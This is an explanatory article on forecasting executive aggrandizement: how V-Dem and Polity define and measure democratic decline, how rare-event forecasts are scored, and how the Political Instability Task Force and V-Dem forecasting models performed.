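# Forecasting executive aggrandizement with early warning indicators

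## What executive aggrandizement is and how forecasts of it are judged

Executive aggrandizement occurs when an elected leader gradually weakens the checks on executive power without a coup. These checks are the courts, legislatures, electoral authorities, news media and other bodies that can stop a president or prime minister or hold them accountable. Executive aggrandizement is one form of democratic backsliding, which is any state-led weakening of the institutions that sustain a democracy.

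Several groups have tried to forecast executive aggrandizement. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, built a statistical model of political crises. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries each year, has produced machine-learning forecasts. Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists about the United States, and the forecasting website Metaculus hosts a Democracy Threat Index. Judging any of these efforts requires a clear idea of the event and a way to score probabilities for rare events.

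### Bermeo's definition

The term "executive aggrandizement" comes from the political scientist Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). It describes elected executives who weaken the checks on their power one at a time, through institutional changes that leave the opposition less able to challenge them. Bermeo defines the process by its legal form. A parliament, a constitutional assembly, or the public in a referendum votes on the change, or a freely elected official lawfully decrees it. The leader can then present the change as the will of the people.

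Turkey is her fullest example. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and passed more than 500 laws in its first two years. A 2004 revision of the penal code exposed journalists to prosecution for covering subjects the state considered controversial. In 2010 voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, and the president gained the power to name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees the judiciary, and more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa had even larger majorities. His call for a constitutional assembly won 82% of the vote, and the assembly then sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its work.

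A coup, by contrast, is an illegal attempt to throw out the sitting executive. Executive aggrandizement is closer to a self-coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright and takes power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counts five self-coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

Election-day fraud is also different, because it openly breaks the law and corrupts a single election. It too has become rarer. She finds that it has been replaced by what she calls strategic manipulation, in which incumbents skew an election months ahead by keeping rivals off the ballot, packing electoral commissions or restricting opponents' airtime. Strategic manipulation often accompanies aggrandizement, and the two can be hard to distinguish in practice.

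### Why it is hard to date

Executive aggrandizement is harder to recognize than a coup because each step may be lawful and resemble ordinary politics. Bermeo points out that established democracies change their election and media laws all the time, and it is often hard to prove that a particular change has a bad purpose. Some of the institutions under attack also have poor democratic records, so even critics of Erdoğan's early reforms saw those reforms as partly democratic. A forecaster therefore does not learn much from counting new laws.

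Executive aggrandizement also doesn't happen on a single day. Lueders and Lust (2017), in *Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes*, contrast Fujimori's self-coup, which has an exact date, with Vladimir Putin's Russia, which passed restrictive media laws in 2005, passed an anti-terrorism law in 2006 that was used against opponents, and tightened limits on assemblies and the internet in 2011. They see no single moment at which Russia stopped being a democracy. New limits on the press may be an early sign of something systematic or part of the normal push and pull that even stable democracies go through.

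So someone has to choose a threshold and decide when a country has crossed it. Most forecasts take their threshold from one of two sets of ratings.

V-Dem asks country experts, mostly researchers, to score hundreds of features of political life, such as how hard a government tries to censor the media. Typically five or more experts rate each feature once a year, though they rescore election items only in election years. A statistical model combines their answers and attaches a range of uncertainty. The March 2026 release covers 179 countries as they stood on 31 December 2025. Researchers still disagree about whether such ratings are biased.

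Polity is older and coarser. *The Polity Project* describes a 21-point scale from -10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), with +6 as the usual threshold for a democracy. Analysts at the Center for Systemic Peace, rather than a large outside panel, code six components once a year, covering how leaders gain office, what constrains them and how open political competition is. The published data cover 167 countries but stop at 2018. The task force withdrew Polity's funding in February 2020, and the centre has since held back or delayed updates.

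V-Dem's main score for present purposes is the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. It has two ingredients. One is the Electoral Democracy Index (call it P), which covers clean elections, voting rights, elected office-holders and the freedoms of speech and association. The other is a liberal component (L), which covers the courts, the legislature, the rule of law and civil liberties. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the formula:

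Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

The first two terms count each component separately. The third multiplies them, so a low score on one reduces how much the other adds. If a leader leaves elections and free speech alone, so that P stays at 0.8, but weakens the courts and parliament until L drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the Liberal Democracy Index falls from 0.72 to 0.54. The Electoral Democracy Index does not change, so a forecast scored on it would miss the aggrandizement.

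V-Dem data also feed a simpler scheme, Regimes of the World, with four classes: closed autocracy, electoral autocracy, electoral democracy and liberal democracy.

The two sets of ratings can disagree badly. For the United States, the Center for Systemic Peace recorded a successful coup on 20 January 2025 and an eight-point fall to a Polity score of 0, well below its threshold for democracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), V-Dem's annual survey, dates the start of the decline to 2024, still classes the country as an electoral democracy at the end of 2025, and calls the decline executive aggrandizement. V-Dem's label fits Bermeo's definition better, since an elected president took office on schedule and nobody suspended the constitution. A 2023 forecast that the United States would stop being a democracy by the end of 2025 would be right by Polity's ratings and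 wrong by V-Dem's.

Lueders and Lust compared 13 datasets and found that they agree closely on how democratic a country is, with average correlations of about 0.85, but much less on when countries backslide, where the average correlation is 0.33. Of the 1,699 cases that at least one measure coded as backsliding, all the available measures agreed on only 145, or 8.5%. Agreement was better when there had been a successful coup. For outright breakdowns of democracy, agreement averaged 50% with a coup and 18% without one. Coups are easy for coders to notice. Executive aggrandizement by definition happens without one, so it is among the cases these datasets identify least reliably.

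In *Episodes of regime transformation*, Maerz, Edgell and colleagues make the most careful attempt to set a threshold for decline. They treat decline as an episode with a beginning and an end. An episode of autocratization (V-Dem's word for any substantial move towards autocracy, whether or not the country starts as a democracy) begins when the Electoral Democracy Index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends if the score stands still for five years, recovers by 0.03 in a single year, or recovers by 0.10 over five. They chose these thresholds by checking them against case histories, and publish software that lets others try different ones.

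Nobody can apply the rule in real time. Falls of 0.01 happen constantly and usually mean nothing, so the first one can be identified as the start only after the total fall passes 0.10. Nord and colleagues, who use the same rule, warn that their count of 44 autocratizing countries in 2025 may grow as later data come in, as their count for 2021 did.

### Three forecasting tasks

People use "early warning" for at least three jobs, and a system that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

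Estimating long-run risk means identifying which countries are likely to lose their checks on the executive over the coming years. The evidence tends to change slowly. It includes the country's wealth, the age of its democracy, and how its parties treat one another. Such an estimate can help a foundation decide where to spend money, but it does not show in which month a judge should expect trouble.

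A warning that a step is near concerns a particular move expected within months, such as a bill to pack a court. The evidence for it is the leader's means and opportunity. Ecuador's 2008 constitution allowed full amendments with a two-thirds majority, and in 2013 Correa's party won 73% of the seats. The legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits in December 2015, and Bermeo wrote afterwards that this came as no surprise. Although she had the benefit of hindsight, anyone who combined those two facts in 2013 could have known more than two years ahead that the government could do it, though not that it would.

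Recognising erosion already under way is measurement, even when it looks like prediction. V-Dem's Watchlist, for example, lists countries at risk of becoming autocratizers. The 2026 edition has eight, including Bulgaria, Portugal and Namibia. Nord and colleagues select them because they have already fallen at least 0.075 of the 0.10 needed to count as autocratizers. The list is useful, but it is very little help in predicting which healthy democracy will be next.

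Mixing up these tasks makes forecasts look better than they are. A model that predicts lower scores for countries whose scores are already falling will often be right. Maerz and colleagues found that of 84 completed episodes of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2019, 65 (77%) ended in breakdown. That figure cannot be the risk facing a country whose scores have just begun to fall, because a decline counts as an episode only after it has grown large, and the denominator leaves out dips that never grew that large.

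Lead time, the gap between a warning and the event it warns of, also depends on whether that event is the start of autocratization or the breakdown of democracy. For Turkey, Maerz and colleagues date the start to 2007 and the breakdown to 2014, so a warning issued in 2010 would have come three years after the first and four years before the second.

Annual data add a further delay. A change made in January 2025 first showed up in V-Dem's scores in March 2026, fourteen months later. This delay hardly mattered when erosion took a decade, but erosion can also happen quickly. The US score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025 alone. According to Nord and colleagues, a comparable decline took over four years in Viktor Orbán's Hungary, and the only larger one-year drops anywhere since 2000 followed military coups or a self-coup.

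### How to score a forecast of a rare event

A forecast has to improve on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases in which it could occur. The base rate depends heavily on how the event is defined. In the data that Lueders and Lust assembled for the decades after the Second World War, backsliding occurred in 2.5% of country-years (one country in one year) by one measure and 11.2% by another. The periods covered by the measures differ somewhat, but most of the gap comes from differences in what counts as backsliding. Across 170 countries, these rates amount to about four and nineteen events a year.

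Suppose there are 170 countries and the annual base rate is 4%, which gives about seven events in a year. A model flags 20 countries as at risk, and four of the seven events happen in those countries.

| | Event happened | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 147 | 150 |
| Total | 7 | 163 | 170 |

The model predicted 4 of the 7 events (57%). It raised 20 alarms, of which 4 were correct (20%) and 16 were false.

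Picking 20 countries at random would catch 0.8 events on average, so the model does about five times better than chance, but four-fifths of its warnings are false alarms. That may be accurate enough for a research group deciding which countries to study more closely, but probably not for a government considering sanctions, since, as Bermeo points out, foreign pressure on lawfully elected leaders will look like an attack on sovereignty.

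Accuracy is the share of all countries that the model classified correctly. It classified 4 + 147 = 151 of 170 correctly, or 89%. A model that never flags any country would classify 163 of 170 correctly, or 96%, while missing every case of aggrandizement. When events are rare, a model can be highly accurate without detecting any of them, so a claim of "96% accurate" may not reflect any forecasting skill.

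The two shares that matter, the share of events caught and the share of alarms that are right, both depend on where the modeller sets the cut-off for an alarm. Suppose a model ranks 170 countries from most to least endangered, and the seven that suffer the event rank 2nd, 6th, 11th, 18th, 30th, 45th and 70th. With 20 alarms, the model catches four of them. Catching all seven would take 70 alarms, and only one in ten would be right. Two common scores avoid this dependence on a single cut-off because they are calculated from the whole ranking.

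**AUC-ROC** is the probability that the model ranks a random country with the event above a random country without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the illustration, the 7 countries with the event and the 163 without it form 1,141 pairs, and the model ranks 987 of them correctly, for a score of 0.87. The score is high even though 80% of the same model's alarms were false, because most of the 163 countries without the event are easy to rank, as when Denmark is compared with a country in crisis.

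**AUC-PR** is harsher because a high score requires finding the rare events with few false alarms. A standard way to calculate it is to go down the list and, at each real event, note what share of the alarms so far were right. Here those shares are 1 out of 2, 2 out of 6, 3 out of 11, and so on down to 7 out of 70, and their average is 0.25. Guessing scores roughly the base rate, 0.04, so the model has real skill but is far from a perfect score of 1. An AUC-PR score is hard to interpret without the base rate, because 0.25 is good here but would be poor for an event that happens in one country in five.

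Rankings don't show the size of the risk, which a decision-maker may badly want to know. A model could put the right countries at the top but give them all a 90% chance when 20% would be correct, and neither of the two scores above would reflect the error.

Mean squared error measures how close forecast probabilities are to outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time gives an error of 0.25. In the illustration, giving every country the 4% base rate yields about 0.039, which is far lower even though the forecast contains no information about any particular country. If the model gives 20% to the countries it flagged and 2% to the rest, its error is about 0.036. A ranking five times better than chance therefore reduces the error by less than a tenth.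 When events are rare, even an uninformative forecast can have a small error, so the useful comparison is with the base-rate forecast.

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a forecaster says 20%, the event should follow about a fifth of the time. The model in the illustration is perfectly calibrated, since the event happened in 4 of the 20 countries it put at 20% and 3 of the 150 it put at 2%. But the forecast of 4% for every country is just as well calibrated. Calibration shows whether readers can take the probabilities at face value. One of the other scores is needed to show whether the probabilities separate dangerous cases from safe ones.

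Checking calibration also takes many events. If 20 countries each face a 20% risk, independently of one another, the number of events will fall between one and seven about 95% of the time. One year's results are therefore weak evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated or gives probabilities that are twice too high. The other scores are nearly as sensitive to small changes in the number of events. If the model had caught one more country, its share of events caught would have risen from 57% to 71%. A forecaster who follows a single country has even less evidence, because a forecast of a 20% chance of breakdown by a given date can be checked against only one outcome, and neither possible outcome would prove it wrong.

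## The Polity-based model of the Political Instability Task Force

In 1994, at the request of a senior Clinton administration official, the CIA set up the State Failure Task Force to look for conditions that tend to precede the breakdown of governments. Its researchers came from universities, non-profits and industry, and they used unclassified data. The group later became the Political Instability Task Force. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, published by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues in January 2010, described the task force's best-known model, which ranks countries by their risk of civil war or regime collapse two years ahead.

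The model has only four inputs. It predicted crises very well in the decade its makers used to test it, but relatively poorly in more recent years. There is even less evidence that it can predict when elected leaders will slowly weaken the checks on their power, mostly because the task force's definition of a crisis excludes such cases.

### What counts as a crisis

Goldstone and colleagues forecast revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, mass killings by the state, and adverse regime changes as a single category, "political instability". A war counts if it kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year.

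Adverse regime change is the event closest to executive aggrandizement. *State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff 2017) usually defines it as a fall of six or more points on the 21-point Polity scale within three years. The fall can result from a coup, decree or referendum, so the lawful route that Bermeo describes could in principle count. About a third of the cases are instead collapses of central authority, like Somalia's in the early 1990s. Marshall and colleagues trust Polity scores only to within two points, so they individually review every case within two points of the threshold, about 15% of those they examine.

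Crises tend to cluster, so the task force merges events that overlap or follow one another within five years into a single episode. Goldstone and colleagues counted 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, in about 7,500 country-years, for a base rate of 1.9%. About half (71) combined several kinds of event, and 44 consisted only of adverse regime changes.

### Matching crises with quiet countries

Because there were so few crises, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed a method from medical research on rare diseases. They compared each country that had a crisis with three that did not, chosen at random from the same region and year.

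Suppose a country in sub-Saharan Africa had a crisis in 1969. The researchers would pick three other countries in the region that had stayed stable from at least 1965 to 1971, then compare all four as they were in 1967 to find what distinguished the first country two years before its crisis. Without the matching, a model could appear accurate just by learning that crises are more common in Africa than in Western Europe.

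The Task Force dropped 24 of the 141 episodes, mainly in newly independent countries, because reliable data from two years earlier were unavailable. That left 117 onsets and 351 controls. The Task Force drew the controls three times to check that the results did not depend on which stable countries were selected.

A logistic regression then estimated how much each characteristic raised the odds of a crisis relative to the matched controls. The researchers tried many candidate predictors, including income, economic growth, inequality, ethnic diversity, oil exports and the share of young people. A model with four predictors did as well as anything else they tried, and neural networks did not do substantially better. The researchers had expected to need a complicated model, perhaps a different one for each type of crisis.

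One predictor is infant mortality relative to the world average, a rough measure of how poor and badly governed a country is. Two others are whether at least four neighbouring countries have major armed conflicts and whether the state discriminates heavily against a minority. Regime type is by far the most powerful predictor.

### Regime type and factionalism

Earlier studies mostly used a country's total Polity score, or split the scale into autocracies, democracies and a middle group called "anocracies". But very different governments in the middle group can have the same total. Goldstone and colleagues instead used two components of the score: how openly a country chooses its chief executive, and how competitive and free its political participation is. They combined these to define five regime types.

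| Regime type | What it looks like | Examples | Odds ratio for adverse regime change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | No real contest for the top office; participation repressed | North Korea, Saudi Arabia | 1 (reference) |
| Partial autocracy | Competitive national elections with tightly controlled participation, or wide participation without a real contest for the top office | Singapore, Jordan | 17 (3 to 94) |
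| Partial democracy without factionalism | Competitive elections, but flawed, or with weakly established participation | (none named separately) | 13 (2 to 80) |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | The same, with polarised, winner-take-all politics | Venezuela in the early 2000s, Thailand before its 2006 coup | 157 (21 to 1,164) |
| Full democracy | Free and fair elections; open, well-established participation | Costa Rica, Mongolia | 3.5 (0.4 to 30) |

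Factionalism, in Polity's sense, means that rival blocs pursue narrow interests at the national level and refuse to compromise, which goes beyond ordinary partisanship. It often comes with mass confrontations and with voter intimidation or election manipulation.

The model classified adverse regime changes better than civil wars. In one sample, it correctly classified 43 of 49 onsets and 129 of 147 controls, or 88% of each. Infant mortality also helped predict onsets, but discrimination did not. Conflict in neighbouring countries mattered with only two of the three sets of controls.

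The odds ratio of 157 compares the odds of adverse regime change in factional partial democracies with those in full autocracies, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a full autocracy had a one-in-a-thousand chance of adverse regime change, an otherwise similar factional partial democracy would have a chance of about 14%. At the ends of the interval, that chance would be 2% or 54%. Forty-nine onsets spread over five regime types are enough to show that factional partial democracies are in much more danger than full autocracies, but they give only a very imprecise estimate of how much more.

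Full autocracy is also an odd reference category for adverse regime change, because a country that scores −5 or lower cannot fall another six points on a scale that stops at −10. Such a country can have an adverse regime change only through collapse or revolution. Comparisons among the more democratic types are more useful. Dividing the published ratios gives a factional partial democracy about 45 times the odds of a full democracy and about 12 times the odds of a partial democracy without factionalism. These differences are still large, but they also have wide uncertainty.

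Popular accounts often state the finding more loosely. In an interview for IGCC's *Is the U.S. Headed Toward Civil War*, Barbara Walter, a political scientist who joined the task force in 2017, called anocracy, the middle of the Polity scale, the most important predictor of instability and civil war. In the 2010 results, however, a position in the middle of the scale was a much weaker warning sign without factional politics than with it. Partial democracies without factionalism were not significantly more prone to civil war than full autocracies.

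### Is the factionalism measure circular?

The political scientist James Vreeland objected in 2008 that Polity's coders consider low-level violence, such as attacks on voters, when deciding whether a country is factional. A model that forecasts civil war from factionalism would then partly be using violence to predict violence.

Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding direct measures of civil violence and protest to the model. If factionalism were only a stand-in for unrest, its effect should then have shrunk, but the odds ratios for regime type and the model's accuracy hardly changed. This seems to me a good answer to the objection as Vreeland put it.

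 It leaves open a different kind of circularity, which matters more for executive aggrandizement.

Polity's coders look for manipulated elections as one sign of factionalism, and incumbents who weaken the checks on their power often manipulate elections too. When the coders label a country factional, they may therefore be recording democratic erosion that has already begun. The component that records factionalism also feeds into the Polity score, and a fall in that score defines most adverse regime changes, so the same coders code both the warning sign and the event it is meant to predict.

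According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Research and Development*, Polity's makers began in 2006 to re-examine the coding of every country with a factional period since 1946, using more detailed news records. By April 2020 they had finished 74 of 167 countries and changed about 20% of the data points. The centre reports that the work strengthened its confidence in the finding, and *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* (Marshall and Cole 2023) still singles out factionalism. But the reviewers already knew which countries had broken down, and they set out to confirm their own result. A check by coders who did not know the outcomes would be more convincing.

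### Testing the model

Crises are much easier to predict in a sample where one case in four ends in crisis than in the real world, where the rate is about one in fifty. Goldstone and colleagues therefore tested the model as if they were forecasting from 1994 onward. They estimated it on data up to that year, ranked every eligible country by its risk for 1995 using conditions in 1993, then added the new year's data and repeated the exercise up to 2004. They excluded countries that were less than two years old or already in crisis.

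There were 21 onsets in those ten years. Eighteen of them (86%) occurred in countries that the model had placed in the top fifth for risk, and 14 were in the top tenth. A random fifth of the countries would have had about four onsets.

The top fifth also included 233 country-years with no onset, so only 18 of 251 alarms (7%) were right. The analyst would have had a list of about 25 countries a year, of which about two would have a crisis at the predicted time.

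The test was also easier than it sounds. The imaginary analyst estimated the weights from past data only, but the researchers had chosen the four predictors and the five regime types using data from the whole period up to 2003. Those data included 17 of the 21 onsets. The model put three of the other four in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are a tiny sample.

In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested the model on years before and after its publication. The model performed relatively poorly in the more recent period.

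The Arab uprisings of 2011 broke out in autocracies that the model rates as fairly safe, but Bowlsby and colleagues found that the uprisings do not account for the whole decline in its performance. The model's performance had varied a great deal over the decades, and it peaked in 1995–2004, the period that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time, and that a successful forecast is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

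Some of the decline could also come from how the researchers chose the predictors, since a model tends to do best on the years used to build it. The two explanations are hard to separate with so few events, but either way the 86% was a poor guide to the model's performance in later years.

### Slow erosion

Very little of this record concerns elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power. The Political Instability Task Force's *Consolidated Problem Set, Historical State Armed Conflicts and Regime Crises, 1955-2018* has 17 new episodes in 2005–2014, the decade after the original test, excluding South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. Ten involve wars. Soldiers took over or backed the takeover in Bangladesh, Fiji, Mauritania and Guinea-Bissau, and protests with military support forced out the president of Madagascar. In Haiti, government collapsed after the 2010 earthquake, which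 no model of political institutions could have predicted.

The only remaining case is Niger, where President Mamadou Tandja dissolved the National Assembly in May 2009 because it stood in the way of a referendum to extend his rule beyond two terms. *Niger*, the Center for Systemic Peace's history of the country's Polity codes, records a drop from 6 to −3 on the day of the dissolution. Bermeo counts this event as the only self-coup in a democracy between 2000 and 2013. It met the six-point rule because the seizure of power was abrupt. The centre dates the end of Niger's last factional period to 1999, so factionalism, the model's strongest warning sign, was probably absent.

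Hungary has no entry on the task force's list after 1957. The six-point rule can easily produce such an absence. If a leader lowered a country's Polity score by one point a year for ten years, the score would go from +9 to −1, from a secure democracy to what Marshall and colleagues class as an autocracy, but it would never fall more than three points in three years. The task force would record ten years of stability. A researcher building the model could even select that country as a control, and its characteristics would then be associated with stability in the regression.

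The inputs would not have helped much with Hungary either. Goldstone and colleagues describe all OECD members as full democracies, and Hungary joined in 1996. On that description, Hungary was a full democracy when Viktor Orbán began his long period in power in 2010, and the model's risk estimates for full democracies and full autocracies were indistinguishable.

Turkey is absent from the new onsets for another reason. The task force records an adverse regime change there from August 2014 to July 2016, and explicitly describes Erdoğan concentrating personal authority. But it counts this change as part of a single episode that began with the 1980 coup and continued through the Kurdish conflict. The model forecasts only for countries that are not already in an episode, so it could not have produced a warning about Turkey.

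Venezuela's case suggests that the model's main idea may be better than its score indicates. Goldstone and colleagues use the country in the early 2000s as an example of factionalism, but the list has no Venezuelan regime change until August 2017, when an assembly loyal to President Nicolás Maduro took over the legislature's powers. An alarm in most of the intervening years would have counted as false, even though Hugo Chávez and then Maduro were weakening the checks on their power. Some of the model's false alarms may have identified a real danger and counted as false only because of the six-point rule. Finding out how many would require rescoring the forecasts against a measure of gradual decline.

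Even then, the model would mostly estimate long-run risk, since infant mortality and regime type usually change slowly. It was about 75% accurate using data from four years before a crisis and a little over 80% accurate using data from two years before.

### A simpler model and the end of the public data

Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, tried to do the same with three predictors: the Polity score, infant mortality, and the number of years since the last crisis. They chose these from a long list by repeatedly adding whichever candidate most improved the AUC-PR, until adding another no longer helped. They then tested the model on years they had not used to build it.

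The data for 1976–2017 have 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years, a base rate of 2.0%. The one-year model has an AUC-PR of 0.108, a little over five times what guessing would give. The two-year model has an AUC-PR of 0.115, but guessing would also score higher over two years because more countries have a crisis in two years than in one. Both models rank countries usefully but produce a great many false alarms, much like the 2010 model.

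More important for executive aggrandizement, Baillie and colleagues got poor results when they modeled each kind of crisis separately, which they attributed to the small number of events. Their published forecasts therefore combine adverse regime changes with wars and mass killings, so a high score for a country could mean any of these. The model also uses the task force's six-point rule and its list of crises.

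They also wanted a model that others could keep running. The 2010 model no longer qualified because the data on state-led discrimination had not been updated since 2009. But on the Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page*, the list of crises, the armed conflict data and the Polity scores now all stop at 2018. Infant mortality is the only one of the four original predictors with a continuing public source, and the three-predictor model also lacks current Polity scores.

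The Center for Systemic Peace links the end of its US government funding in 2020 to automation. It says a task force consultant had developed an algorithm to produce Polity scores, and that new scores from the centre's own analysts would have served to check the algorithm's output. The task force may still make forecasts for the government, but its public record has stopped. George Mason University's *Political Instability Task Force* page presents the 2010 article as the latest global model and refers readers to the centre for anything newer.

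The centre still codes some countries, including the United States. It changed its coding of US political competition to "factional" in 2016, which it says put the country at high risk under the task force's model, and it recorded an adverse regime change there in January 2025. This is limited evidence of a successful warning nine years ahead, because the centre assigned both codes, V-Dem still classed the country as an electoral democracy at the end of 2025, and the centre described the 2016 warning in the same notice that reported the 2025 event.

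## V-Dem's machine-learning forecasts of democratic decline

The six-point Polity rule often misses slow erosion. In 2019 V-Dem started Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions, a project to forecast these transitions, which slow erosion can set off. The project's forecasts did much better than chance in tests on past years. Its first real list of endangered countries also seems to have beaten chance, but V-Dem keeps revising the ratings used to judge outcomes, so even the number of correct predictions is uncertain.

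An adverse regime transition is a fall in a country's Regimes of the World class from one year to the next, for example from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy. In *Varieties of Forecasts*, Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) estimated the risk of at least one such fall over two years in each of 169 countries. They gave Hungary and Poland as prominent examples and wrote that nobody had yet offered a public forecast of this kind.

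The forecast event is broader than executive aggrandizement. It includes Thailand's 2014 coup and Bangladesh's fall in 2012, when the government used violence against protesters. It also includes electoral autocracies becoming closed ones. Among democracies, though, most falls into autocracy are gradual. In *Democracy Facing Global Challenges*, Lührmann, Gastaldi and colleagues (2019) listed nine democracies that broke down in the decade to 2018 and attributed eight of the breakdowns to gradual erosion. The ninth was Mali, where the army seized power in 2012.

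### How the model works

The model forecasts 2017 and 2018 using 2016 data on more than 400 variables for each country. Most of the variables are V-Dem's own ratings, and the rest cover GDP, population, ethnic groups' access to power, coups and armed conflict.

Three algorithms each turn these data into a probability. The first is a logistic regression, the method behind the task force's model, with a penalty that shrinks the weights of weak predictors, often to zero. The second is a random forest, which grows many decision trees on random parts of the data and averages their predictions. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether censorship is above a certain level and whether the country has had a recent coup. The third, a gradient boosted forest, grows its trees one after another, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The published risk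 is the simple average of the three probabilities.

The model has more variables than events to learn from. Warode, Winkler and Wirth (2022), in *Data for Democracy*, built a similar model from more than 430 indicators but counted only 335 falls since 1970. With so many variables, an algorithm can easily find coincidental patterns, so the results that matter are those for years outside its training data.

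The project's tests imitate real forecasting year by year, as Goldstone and colleagues' test did. Morgan and colleagues trained the model on data from 1970–2009, used data from 2010 to forecast 2011–2012, and then moved forward a year at a time. However, V-Dem revises its ratings of past years with each release, and the latest tests use the 2022 release throughout. The model therefore had an advantage over a forecaster working in early 2011, who would have had to use the ratings as they stood then.

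### What the accuracy scores mean for choosing countries

The V-Dem Institute's *V-Forecast* page reports an AUC-ROC of 0.85 and an AUC-PR of 0.45 for test forecasts covering 2010–2019. Random guessing would score 0.50 on AUC-ROC and, according to V-Dem, 0.04 on AUC-PR.

Easy comparisons inflate the AUC-ROC, so the AUC-PR is more useful for choosing which countries to watch. If someone worked down the ranked list to a country whose democracy declined, on average about 45% of the alarms up to that point would be correct.

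The score of 0.04 for guessing is probably too low. Morgan and colleagues describe 4% as the chance of a fall over any two-year period, but it looks more like the rate for a single year. Warode and colleagues counted 335 falls against nearly 7,700 country-years without one, which is a rate of 4.2% a year. In 2017–2018, 8.3% of countries fell. If guessing would score about 0.08, the model is five to six times better than guessing, rather than eleven. That is still good, and similar to the improvement Baillie and colleagues achieved for political crises.

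Lührmann and colleagues published one of the tests in enough detail to show what a user would have seen. The ten countries forecast to be most at risk for 2017–2018 were Kenya, Guinea-Bissau, Moldova, Albania, the Philippines, Togo, Mali, Lesotho, Ivory Coast and Kosovo, and democracy declined in five of them.

| | Fell in 2017–2018 | Did not fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most at risk | 5 | 5 | 10 |
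| All other countries | 9 | 150 | 159 |
| Total | 14 | 155 | 169 |

Ten countries picked at random would have included about one that fell, so an aid agency with the staff to follow ten countries would have done far better using this list. But nine of the 14 falls happened in countries not on the list. The scores for this window, 0.81 for AUC-ROC and 0.37 for AUC-PR, were also a little below the ten-year averages.

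Outside the top group, the forecasts hardly distinguish one country from another, so they are very little help in deciding which of two countries deserves more attention. Ferrari (2020), in *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)*, reports that three-quarters of the risk scores lie between 3.8% and 5.6%. These scores may well be about right on average, since 9 of the 159 countries outside the top ten (5.7%) had an adverse regime transition in the test.

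### Scoring the 2019–2020 list

In May 2019 V-Dem published its first forecast for a period whose outcomes were not yet known. The ten countries it ranked most at risk for 2019–2020 were, in order, the Philippines, Fiji, Mali, Hungary, Guatemala, Kosovo, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Tanzania. Four of them had also been in the top ten for 2017–2018.

Lührmann and colleagues gave a 75% chance that at least two of the ten countries would fall. If the risks were equal and independent, each country had about a 25% chance of falling, so the forecast implied that most of them would probably not fall.

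V-Dem's next two annual reports show a lower class for at least three of the ten. They also show one very large miss.

| Country | Place on the list | Earlier class | Later class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | 2nd | Electoral democracy | Electoral autocracy in 2020 |
| Mali | 3rd | Electoral democracy, close to the line | Electoral autocracy in 2019 |
| Hungary | 4th | Electoral democracy | Electoral autocracy, first dated to 2019 and then to 2018 |
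| India | Not in the top ten | Electoral democracy | Electoral autocracy in 2020 |

By the classifications V-Dem published at the time, the list of ten countries had at least three hits and at most seven false alarms, which is consistent with the forecast of two or more hits. If 14 countries fell, as in the previous window, a random list of ten would include three or more of them only about one time in 20.

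Hungary's place in that count is doubtful, though. When the list came out, Swissinfo noted that Hungary would be the first former liberal democracy in recent times to break down. The V-Dem Institute (2020) then counted Hungary among seven democracies that became electoral autocracies between 2018 and 2019, which made the forecast a hit. A year later, the V-Dem Institute (2021) dated the change to 2018, before V-Dem had published the forecast. The revised date puts the change in the 2017–2018 window, where it counts as a miss because Hungary was not in the top ten for that window.

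Without Hungary, the minimum is two hits, and a random list would do that well about one time in five. Even those two are not completely secure. V-Dem counted 99 democracies at the end of 2018 in its 2019 report and 87 at the end of 2019 in its 2020 report, a drop of 12, but only seven democracies became electoral autocracies that year. The gap suggests that V-Dem also revised several countries' classes for 2018. Fiji could be one of them, since comparing an old report with a new one cannot separate a real fall from a revision. A proper score for all ten countries would take both the starting and final classes from a single edition of the data, then repeat the count with other editions to see how much the result changes.

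India's absence from the top ten is a clearer failure for anyone who relied on the list, because India was the world's largest democracy. The model may still have given it a fairly high risk, since the list showed only ten countries. V-Dem's analysts did better in their 2020 report a year later, which described India as on the verge of losing its status as a democracy and pointed to shrinking space for the media, civil society and the opposition. They could see that India's scores were already close to the threshold for democracy, so their warning was partly a measurement of a decline under way.

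False alarms are also hard to interpret, because governments and activists may have acted on the warnings and prevented a decline, as Morgan and colleagues hoped they would. One list of ten countries is not enough to tell whether a country that stayed in its class was safe all along or was helped by such action.

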